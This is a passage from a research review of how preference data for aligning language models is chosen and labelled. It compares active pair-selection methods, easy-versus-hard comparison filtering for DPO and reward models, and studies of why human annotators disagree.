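*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) varied only which two responses to each prompt were compared. Thirty open models, with half a billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each selection rule then picked two of the 30 responses to every prompt for a single comparison. Most rules used an ensemble of small reward models to estimate each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Qwen 3 235B, a large open model, provided the labels by scoring responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

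Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with DPO and tested it on four benchmarks. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested how well it ranked responses. The table gives the gains over the base model in points out of 100. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

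| Rule | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A likely best response and its strongest challenger | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst response | +12.7 | +31.2 |
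| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst of all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response over a small model's, with no label | +13.7 | +10.0 |

For fine-tuning, the uncertainty rule did worse than random choice. So did the two rules that search for the best response by minimising regret, the quality lost when they don't choose it. The rules that look for a large gap in quality gained more than twice as much as random choice. With DRTS and DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better model than 60,000 chosen at random.

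One of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge and accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the average gain is 8.3 points for DRTS, 3.6 for random choice and 1.6 for InfoMax, so the order stays the same.

The datasets show why the other rules did badly. InfoMax often chose responses from small, older models because their erratic quality was hard to predict. The regret rules often paired two excellent responses. DPO learns little from a choice between two almost equally good answers, while a strong answer paired with a weak one provides a clear training signal.

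DeltaQwen, which collects no labels, produced the fine-tuned model with the best score. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's is better. So for fine-tuning on ordinary prompts, the contrast between the responses mattered more than anyone's judgement of them. This weakens the case for using experts to label such pairs, since a large difference in quality is usually the easiest to judge. But DeltaQwen trained a poor reward model and lost much of its advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training methods.

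Random pairs did well for reward models, probably because they cover every kind of response, including mediocre ones. The large-gap rules lead in the table, but their advantage for reward models is less certain than it looks. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, DRTS averaged +27.7 and DeltaUCB +28.2, about the same as the +27.8 for random choice in the table. For fine-tuning, the repeated runs still averaged more than 10 points.

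Melikidze and colleagues selected response pairs but left the selection of prompts to future work. Every prompt in the pool, whether easy, contested or dangerous, was eligible for one comparison, and the savings came from learning more from each prompt. Their result supports showing annotators two clearly different responses, but it doesn't support skipping contested prompts, which may also have a good pair of responses.

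### Where uncertainty does pay

Uncertainty rules do better when labels are used to measure quality. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden scores. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs, updates the estimated scores after each round of comparisons, and then favours pairs whose predicted outcome is close to 50–50. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better.

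Fisher information predicts this advantage, and the conditions of the simulation strongly favored it. Each item had one true score, and the simulated choices followed a known formula that made outcomes less predictable when scores were closer. The simulation involved no people or language model. The items also shared no features, so comparing two of them gave no direct information about the other 98. Random comparisons are less wasteful with a language model because its responses share features.

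*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Google's 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma. For each prompt, Gemma writes 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which response in each possible pair will be preferred. The algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels.

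In one example from the experiment, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least variation is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which the rule avoids because they mean the same thing. The pair with the most variation is "positive" and "Neutral.", and a label on that pair gives the reward model information.

The tenfold saving comes only partly from selection. The ordinary version collected all its labels on responses from the starting model, while the new one updated the language model after every batch of 64 labels. This online updating brought a large improvement even with random pairs. The algorithm also didn't select prompts, but took them in random order.

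Uncertain pairs helped Gemma but hurt the model in ActiveUltraFeedback, probably because the two experiments used the labels differently. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues trained the model directly on the selected pairs. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to improve a reward model, which then scored the other responses, and Gemma also learned from pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Uncertain pairs taught the reward model what people prefer, and pairs with a large gap in score helped teach Gemma how to respond. The responses also came from different sources. All 16 of Gemma's came from the current model, so the selection rule could not end up favouring erratic old models, as InfoMax did.

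### Choosing prompts by committee

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) more directly addresses which prompts deserve a label. For each prompt, the model writes 20 responses and each member of a committee of reward models votes for the best one. The method then routes prompts with high vote entropy to an expensive judge, while the committee labels the rest.

To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, the researchers compared selecting prompts by committee disagreement with sending the same share to the judge at random. In three paired runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, committee disagreement gave a higher average win-rate at every budget. This is good evidence for the selection rule because the two versions were otherwise the same.

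The saving in labels also appeared on AlpacaEval 2, where a separate AI judge scored the models. A small Qwen model trained with AERO reached a win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 labels. The closest rival method, which chose pairs actively but did not route prompts by disagreement, reached 14.2% with 45,300 labels. For the Llama model, AERO again used fewer labels, but the two scores were too close to separate.

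AERO keeps pairs for the expensive judge when each committee member is fairly confident but the members differ. It discards a pair if the members' individual predictions are, on average, closer to even than about 71 to 29. Results became slightly worse when the researchers switched this filter off. AERO's success therefore supports labelling prompts on which models disagree, but it provides little evidence about prompts on which people disagree.

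### The value of correcting a confident mistake

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test of prompt selection because an answer key settles what is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and gets a reward for each attempt whose final answer matches the key. Without a key, training can treat the model's most common answer as correct, but when that answer is wrong, training reinforces the error and the model may collapse.

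In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which problems should get an answer key if only 20% can have one. They judge a key by how much it would change the training signal. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, answering 12 five times and 15 three times. Without a key, training would reward the attempts that gave 12 and penalise those that gave 15. If 12 is right, the key changes nothing. If 15 is right, the key reverses every signal. If both answers are wrong, the key stops the reward for 12, but there is no correct attempt to reward instead.

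The size of the change is called the corrective advantage gap. The calculation subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, once using the majority answer and once using the key. If every reward is zero, all the results are zero. The gap is the distance between the two resulting lists. It is 0 if 12 is right, 5.7 if 15 is right and 2.8 if neither is. An uncertainty rule gives all three cases the same score, because the attempts split five to three in each. If seven attempts gave 12 and one gave the correct 15, the gap would again be 5.7, but an uncertainty rule would rank the problem lower because the model seems more certain.

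Calculating the gap requires the answer key, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the gap from signals such as the spread of answers, the length of the attempts and the model's internal state. Their method, CARE, accepts the majority answer where it looks reliable, obtains answer keys where the predicted gap is large, and drops the remaining problems.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, CARE averaged 43.6% on six sets of mathematics problems, close to the 44.6% that the model reached with every answer key. Random choice averaged 35.5%, and choosing by entropy averaged 36.9%. With the two smaller Qwen models, entropy did slightly worse than random choice.

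Part of CARE's lead comes from leaving some problems out of training. The other methods trained on the majority answer for every problem without a key, and all of them improved when the researchers removed those problems. But CARE did worse when it got keys for a random selection of the problems with unreliable majority answers, so the choice of which problems got keys also mattered.

Expert annotation should therefore target prompts where an expert would overturn the current answer, including those on which the model is confident. These are harder to find in preference data. CARE's classifiers learn which majority answers are likely to be wrong from an answer key that is always correct, but a question about disciplining a pet may have no single right answer for them to learn.

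### What changes when people supply the labels

All the experiments on preferences between language model responses described so far in this section used labels from AI judges or reward models. This made large comparisons affordable, but it also removed much of what makes a prompt contested. AERO's judge is a fixed reward model that always scores the same pair the same way. Asghari and colleagues added random variation to their simulated choices, but every choice still came from one set of scores. Neither setup can represent two groups of annotators who want different things, so neither can show whether an expert label is worth paying for on a prompt where such groups disagree.

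The judge's errors may also bias the comparison between selection rules. The Qwen judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in one test. An AI judge is probably more reliable when one response is much better than the other, which would favour rules that look for large gaps in quality. Close pairs might be more useful when labelled by an expert who can separate two plausible legal answers than they were with the Qwen judge, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test this.

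A judge's blind spots can also distort the measurement. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B trained on Beaver-7B's labels until all 16 of its sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate as judged by Beaver-7B rose above 70%. An empty answer is harmless in a sense, but no physician or lawyer would prefer it to a useful one.

The choice of judge can reverse the result. In the harmlessness experiments, active selection had the higher average win-rate for all three models when Beaver-7B was the judge, although two of the differences were tiny. With the same prompts, starting models and selection rule, but GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection was ahead for all three, by as much as 85% to 66%. Replacing the AI judge with a panel of experts could also change which method comes out ahead.

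Few tests use human labels, and their results conflict. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random sampling on Anthropic's preference data. But in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, none of the active methods outperformed its random version on crowd workers' judgements of simulated control tasks. Both tests took their labels from existing datasets, and neither had domain experts judge professional answers.

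## Experiments that train on easy or on difficult comparisons

Other experiments use comparisons that already have labels. The researchers sort a public dataset by difficulty, train models on different parts of it and test which model answers better. Some conclude that developers should discard the difficult comparisons, while others conclude that developers should keep almost only the difficult ones.

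### Leaving out the difficult half

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the same comparisons are difficult for different models. They trained four models with DPO, ten times each on different samples of data. For 300 held-out comparisons, they recorded the training step after which the model reliably favoured the preferred response. Ranking the comparisons by this step gave much the same order in all 40 runs.

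Checking every comparison after every training step is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper measure. They trained a model on half the dataset and calculated its DPO loss on each comparison in the other half. If g is the reward gap in favour of the response that the label prefers, this held-out loss is

ln(1 + exp(−g))

The loss is 0.05 for a gap of 3, 0.69 for a gap of zero and 3.05 for a gap of −3, where the model strongly favours the response that the label rejects. Averaging the loss over three random splits of the data produced a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.93 with the order in which the models learned.

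Selective DPO trains only on the easiest comparisons, those with the lowest loss, in order from easiest to hardest. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge's ratings, it keeps half of about 61,000 comparisons. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when trained on the easy half than on the whole set. Shuffling the easy half made little difference, so the improvement came from leaving out the harder comparisons, not from the order.

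On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO had a win rate of 28.9% with Mistral 7B, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the figures were 25.3% and 15.5%. Gao and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, which AI judges tend to prefer. The benchmark's length correction reduces the gains from 16 and 10 percentage points to 12 and 7.

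Wrong labels could explain why performance drops when training reaches the most difficult comparisons. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of comparisons in Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset of 7,000. Mistral's performance still dropped when training reached them. This suggests that most of the original labels were right, but many could still have been wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would correct those 30% and make the other 70% wrong. A better test used a separate reward model to correct only the UltraFeedback labels that it classified as wrong, and this raised win rates by less than one point.

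The examples suggest more than one cause. In one of the three most difficult comparisons for Mistral, the task is to say whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The answer labeled as better is long and excited and begins "Oh my gosh!", while the rejected answer is "Yes." Near the point where Mistral's performance starts to fall, the labels are right but the tasks take skill, such as adding 62,944,725 to a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.

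Gao and colleagues argue that difficult comparisons exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-7k, adding comparisons in order from easy to difficult, and fitted a curve to the win rates. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. A much larger model might therefore learn from nearly all of the data, although three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for this.

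Leaving out difficult comparisons also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping the easiest 60% of comparisons instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing mathematics data and partly to answers in the wrong format. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points.

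### Keeping the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They take a model already trained on preferences, calculate its reward gap for each labelled comparison, and keep the 10% with the smallest gaps.

Their argument starts from the size of the DPO gradient, which is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(g)) × (how strongly the gap responds to a change in the model's parameters)

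The first factor is the Bradley-Terry gradient, which is 0.05 when the scores of the two responses differ by 3 and 0.5 when they are equal, so near-ties change the model more. Qi and colleagues add that near-ties carry the most information.

The first factor keeps rising as the gap becomes more negative, and reaches 0.95 at −3. Qi and colleagues set this case aside because in well-aligned data the model should not score the rejected response higher. But their method ranks comparisons by the signed gap, so one with a gap of −3 comes before any near-tie. If the model scores the rejected response higher in more than 10% of comparisons, every comparison the method selects will have a negative gap, and the argument about near-ties will apply to none of them.

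The argument has other gaps. When two responses are almost identical, like "16.1 km" and "about 16.1 kilometres", changing the parameters tends to move their probabilities together, so the second factor can be small. The scoring model also differs from the model being trained. At the start of DPO, the model being trained has a gap of exactly zero on every comparison, so the first factor is 0.5 for all of them.

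The method nevertheless beat random selection in the experiments. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of each of four datasets, one with human preferences and three with automated labels. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher after training on the tenth with the smallest gaps than after training on a random tenth. Training on the smallest-gap tenth also beat training on the full data for three datasets and matched it on UltraFeedback, at 18.4%. On Skywork, one of those three, even a random tenth beat the full data.

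Reward models gained less. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, training on the pairs with the smallest gaps gave a better total score than training on a random tenth for all four datasets, but beat training on the full data for only one. Accuracy fell most on reasoning. With Skywork, it was 84% for the full data, 63% for a random tenth and 61% for the smallest gaps.

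Another result gives reason to worry about negative gaps. On SHP, the dataset with human preferences, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% of gaps scored 63%, while one trained on the lowest 10% scored 71%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the low score, because the lowest 5% is about 19,000 comparisons, three times as many as in the tenth of UltraFeedback that produced a score of 73%. Wrong labels at the bottom of the ranking would explain the pattern better.

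### Near-ties and reversed comparisons

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested near-ties and negative gaps separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random comparisons and used it to calculate the gap for the rest of the dataset. They then trained new copies of the starting model on 2,000 comparisons from different parts of the ranking by gap. People had labelled the summaries and the dialogue, and an AI judge had rated the responses in UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

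| Training data | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest positive gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Gaps near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Near-ties were 3 to 6 points worse than random choice, while comparisons with the most negative gaps were 27 to 52 points worse. A ranking that puts both at the difficult end therefore groups mildly unhelpful comparisons with very harmful ones. The models also learned the comparisons with negative gaps about as quickly as those with large positive gaps, so these comparisons don't seem to exceed the models' capacity. However, learning them makes the models' answers worse.

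Selecting comparisons with large positive gaps did not always work either, and on the summaries it did much worse than random selection. Deng and colleagues got more reliable results by also scoring each comparison with a separate reward model and keeping those where both scores clearly supported the label, which gave win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7%.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, by Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), also favours large gaps, using Anthropic's human-labelled data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Most comparisons in such datasets have one label, so training treats a response that 55% of people would prefer the same as one that 95% would prefer. Lin and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error in the training loss. One factor in the formula falls when the preferred response's average chance of winning is high and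 varies little between comparisons. But the other factor, the average squared reward gap, rises when small gaps are removed, so the formula does not prove that filtering helps.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained a first reward model on all the data, ranked the comparisons by the absolute size of the gap, and trained a second reward model on those with the largest gaps. They used the second model to train three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. Keeping 40% to 60% of the comparisons gave the best results. For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 90% of the time, compared with 80% when the reward model was trained on all the data. The filter also made the gaps more uniform, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from larger gaps or more uniform ones.

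Oddly, the filtered data made the reward models give higher probabilities to the responses people had preferred, but did not make them more accurate on held-out human labels. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training comparisons twelve times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the comparisons in the fifth with the largest gaps, and on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Small gaps thus help identify comparisons that a judge decides inconsistently, but they do not show whether people would disagree because of taste or error.

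### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by held-out loss, and Qi and colleagues measure it by the signed gap, but the loss always falls as the gap rises. With the same scoring model, both measures would therefore rank the comparisons in the same order of difficulty, and Selective DPO would discard the comparisons that Qi and colleagues keep. The difference between their formulas cannot explain their disagreement.

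The scoring model is a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues score each comparison with copies of the target model trained on the rest of the same dataset, so a high loss means that the label conflicts with the other labels or that the task requires a skill the model has not learned. Qi and colleagues use a public model trained by other researchers on other data. A negative gap may then reflect only a difference in taste between two sources of labels, and the target model may still be able to learn something from the comparison. When Qi and colleagues tried two other public models on Skywork, the reward model's total changed by only about one point, but they did not try a model trained on part of the dataset.

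Much of the remaining confusion comes from using one word for two kinds of gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that some studies favour large gaps according to a separate reward model, while others favour small gaps according to the language model itself. The two are compatible because one response may be clearly better even though the language model has not yet learned to prefer it. Such a comparison has a large gap on the first measure and a small one on the second. Huang and colleagues score each comparison by the absolute size of the reward model's gap minus that of the language model's gap. Training on the top 40% by this score beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points for two models on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length. Selecting by either gap alone also beat random selection, but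 by less.

The score uses absolute values because signed gaps can select wrong labels. In one comparison, the reward model favoured the wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting signed gaps gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the wrong label would look extremely valuable. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, which is below average.

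Differences between datasets explain less, because studies of the same dataset also disagree. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues got disastrous results from training on the comparisons with the most negative gaps, while Qi and colleagues did slightly better than random choice with the smallest signed gaps. On Anthropic's data, Lin and colleagues report that keeping the smallest absolute gaps produced reward models with less than 50% accuracy. Qi and colleagues' reward model, trained on the smallest signed gaps in that data, scored 70.5% on RewardBench, against 68.0% for a random tenth. The studies in each pair differ in the scoring model, the share of data kept and the test, and nobody has varied those one at a time.

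Qi and colleagues report that Selective DPO did worse than their own method. But they limited it to 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too little data hurts its performance. Qi and colleagues also describe it as selecting data by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which does not match the original procedure.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tried to reproduce Selective DPO, with mixed results. Selective DPO raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but its length-corrected rate was slightly below that of ordinary DPO, at 8.9% against 9.4%. For a version of Llama that already followed instructions, the length-corrected rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. A score that low may mean that the run failed.

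Pang and colleagues also show that the value of a near-tie depends on the training method. They measured the difficulty of UltraFeedback comparisons by the difference between an AI judge's ratings of the two responses. With DPO, 5,000 comparisons with large differences produced a better model than 5,000 with small ones, which fits the success of large-gap pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback. DPO rewards the model only for making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and it can do that by making both less likely. If the probability of the preferred response falls from 1% to 0.8% and that of the rejected one from 1% to 0.4%, the loss improves even though the model is less likely to write the better answer.

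They avoided this by using DPO for most comparisons and supervised fine-tuning for about 7,400 near-ties. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred response. For Llama 3 8B, this did better on AlpacaEval 2 than dropping the near-ties, after correction for length. The benefit may come from the text of a good answer rather than from knowing which of two good answers was slightly better, so the result doesn't show that the labels on the near-ties were very useful.

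*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) found, in theory and in image classification, that it is best to keep difficult examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce. Hacohen and colleagues' pool of easy and hard items follows the same logic. This rule cannot explain opposite results on the same 61,000 comparisons, and it assumes that the labels on difficult examples are mostly right.

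For DPO on existing labels, the evidence favours comparisons with a clear difference in quality. Four of these studies support them in some form, usually with gains of several points, though Qi and colleagues found an advantage of about one point over random choice on AlpacaEval 2. The evidence is stronger against negative gaps than against near-ties.

### Labels not yet bought

A developer cannot apply most of these rules before buying labels. Suppose a reward model scores response A 3 points higher than response B. If an annotator picks A, the held-out loss is 0.05 and the comparison counts as easy, but if the annotator picks B, the loss is 3.05 and the same comparison counts as very difficult. Selective DPO therefore reduces training time but not the amount of annotation needed. A developer who buys 5,000 labels at $4 each and trains on the easier half pays $8 for each label used.

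The absolute gap is a poor guide to which comparisons experts should label, even though it is available in advance. Of 2,500 expert labels on comparisons with a gap of 3, about 2,375 would only confirm the prediction of a well-calibrated reward model, and those 2,375 would cost $9,500.

How to interpret a label that the language model strongly opposes also depends on who or what supplied it. Huang and colleagues had good reason to distrust such labels when they came from a reward model. But if a pharmacist rejects a drug-dose answer that the language model strongly favours, the language model is probably wrong, and a filter that removes negative gaps would discard the pharmacist's correction.

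These methods may be more useful for finding cheap labels that experts should check. A developer with 60,000 labels from an AI judge could rank them by held-out loss and send the worst to experts, who could correct the mistakes and set aside the near-ties. But dropping those comparisons takes no expert time, so expert review is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than dropping them does. None of these studies had experts relabel the difficult comparisons, so they don't show whether it would.

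Whether difficult comparisons appear useful will also depend on the test. A developer who looked only at Mistral's win rate after Selective DPO, and not at its mathematics score, would have concluded that the difficult comparisons were worthless. The developer could make the same mistake about comparisons on drug doses.

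## Why annotators disagree: studies of repeated labels

When a comparison has only one label and that label conflicts with a model's prediction, researchers can't tell whether the annotator made a careless mistake, misread the prompt or prefers short answers. With several labels on the same item, they can start to separate these cases. For a long time, researchers used repeated labels mainly to check quality, and blamed disagreement on careless annotators or vague instructions.

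### From noise to information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement often carries information about the item. They asked medical experts and crowd workers to read sentences from medical texts and name the relation between two highlighted terms. Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about the Second World War, when people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were scarce. They disagreed because the sentence does not clearly state either relation.

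The experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and their knowledge sometimes misled them. One sentence mentions a physician who identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as stating that one causes the other, which they knew to be true, while the crowd workers read it literally and marked no relation. On the sentences where the experts did agree, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95% of the time. Crowd workers were therefore a good substitute for experts on this task, which was to report what a sentence says. Judging whether a drug dose is safe requires knowledge from outside the text.

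Aroyo and Welty also warn that detailed guidelines can remove disagreement without improving the labels. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital counted as evidence that she was located there.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied natural language inference, where people judge whether a statement follows from a text. They found that disagreement very often persisted when they collected more ratings or gave annotators more context. They also found that the uncertainty of the best models of the time did not resemble the disagreement among people, which is a problem for any developer who uses model uncertainty as a substitute for repeated labels.

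In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. For example, when someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend answers, "I'm just mad at my agent," one annotator may reasonably label the answer a yes and another a no. According to Plank, at least 20% of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's items have plausible variation. Discarding such items is risky, because Plank cites earlier work in which training only on high-agreement items produced worse models.

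Plank concedes that separating errors from plausible variation is still an open problem. Gruber and colleagues point out that the usual approach is circular, because researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use that subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues avoided that circularity by reading the comparisons on which people disagreed. They used two datasets, both built mainly on prompts from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, who said which response they preferred and whether the preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five annotators each, who scored both responses separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference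 as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement comparisons that the original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

In one study, a comparison counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this rule, preferences diverged on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Careless mistakes could produce disagreement at close to these rates even if all annotators wanted the same thing. If one response were always clearly better and each annotator independently picked the wrong one 10% of the time, four annotators would split on 34% of comparisons and three annotators on 27%. Mistakes are a less likely explanation for the 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

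Zhang and colleagues grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories, which they developed from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new comparisons from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What the responses differ in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
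|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
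| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum written as "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false statement that some annotators miss or forgive | 14% | 24% |

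Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The datasets differ most on safety and refusals, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Errors contribute to 14% of the diverging comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares are rough, since even with a sample of 100, the 14% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

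The counting rule also affects how contested a dataset looks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, count a MultiPref comparison as contested whenever annotators preferred opposite responses, however slightly, and find that 46% of comparisons qualify. They also report that annotators gave fully consistent answers about harmlessness on 87% of the comparisons. In many of those, presumably, neither response was harmful. Even so, a developer looking for disagreement in this dataset would find far more over helpfulness than over harm.

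### What reward models learn from a split

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses almost equally when people are divided between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, holding out 500 comparisons from each dataset. One type of reward model predicted the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. When trained on scores averaged over annotators, it gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed which was better, and 1.22 points when their preferences diverged. The difference was 1.34 points when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. Only agreed ties had a clearly smaller difference, at 0.86 points.

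In the experiment, training on all the individual MultiPref labels did not solve this. If three of four annotators prefer response A, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts 75%, but the model can only do that if it can predict from the text that annotators will disagree. Training on all the labels made the model less certain about everything. Its average probability for the response it rated higher fell from 79% to 67% on agreed preferences and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties, and it still did not distinguish diverging preferences from agreed ones. Reinforcement learning with such a model will push a language model towards the length most annotators prefer about as strongly as towards a correct answer.

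Distributional reward models predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues' version gives each response a mean and a standard deviation. When an annotator compares two responses, a difference in reward of up to 0.5 counts as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and beyond that as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each category matches the annotators' labels.

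Suppose the mean difference is 0.5 in favour of A. If its standard deviation is also 0.5, the model predicts that 48% of annotators will call it a tie, 48% will slightly prefer A, and almost nobody will significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 31% will significantly prefer A and 16% will significantly prefer B. A model with a single score for each response would give a gap of 0.5 in both cases.

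Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each model separated diverging comparisons from agreed ones. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random diverging comparison as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.40 to 0.49. The best distributional models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, each 0.16 higher than a single-score Bradley-Terry model. They predicted which response annotators preferred about as accurately as the single-score models did.

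An AUROC of 0.65 is useful for ranking thousands of comparisons but too low to trust on any single comparison. The newer model by Wang and colleagues has a similar limitation. It draws many possible rewards for each response and checks whether they form separate clusters. They did so for 38% of the HelpSteer2 responses on which people's helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 56% of those on which the ratings differed by more. About 43% of all the responses had ratings more than a point apart, so selecting only responses with separate clusters would raise that share to only about 53%.

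AI judges are no better at recognising when annotators disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref comparisons where annotators agreed and 74% of those where they diverged. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 65% and 57%. A developer who sends experts only the comparisons that an AI judge cannot decide would miss most of the disagreement.

### The same annotators with a different question

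The ten categories describe disagreement as a property of the prompt and the responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether it is. They took 720 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and recruited 33 computer science students. Two students judged each comparison in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one and said whether it was a little or much better.

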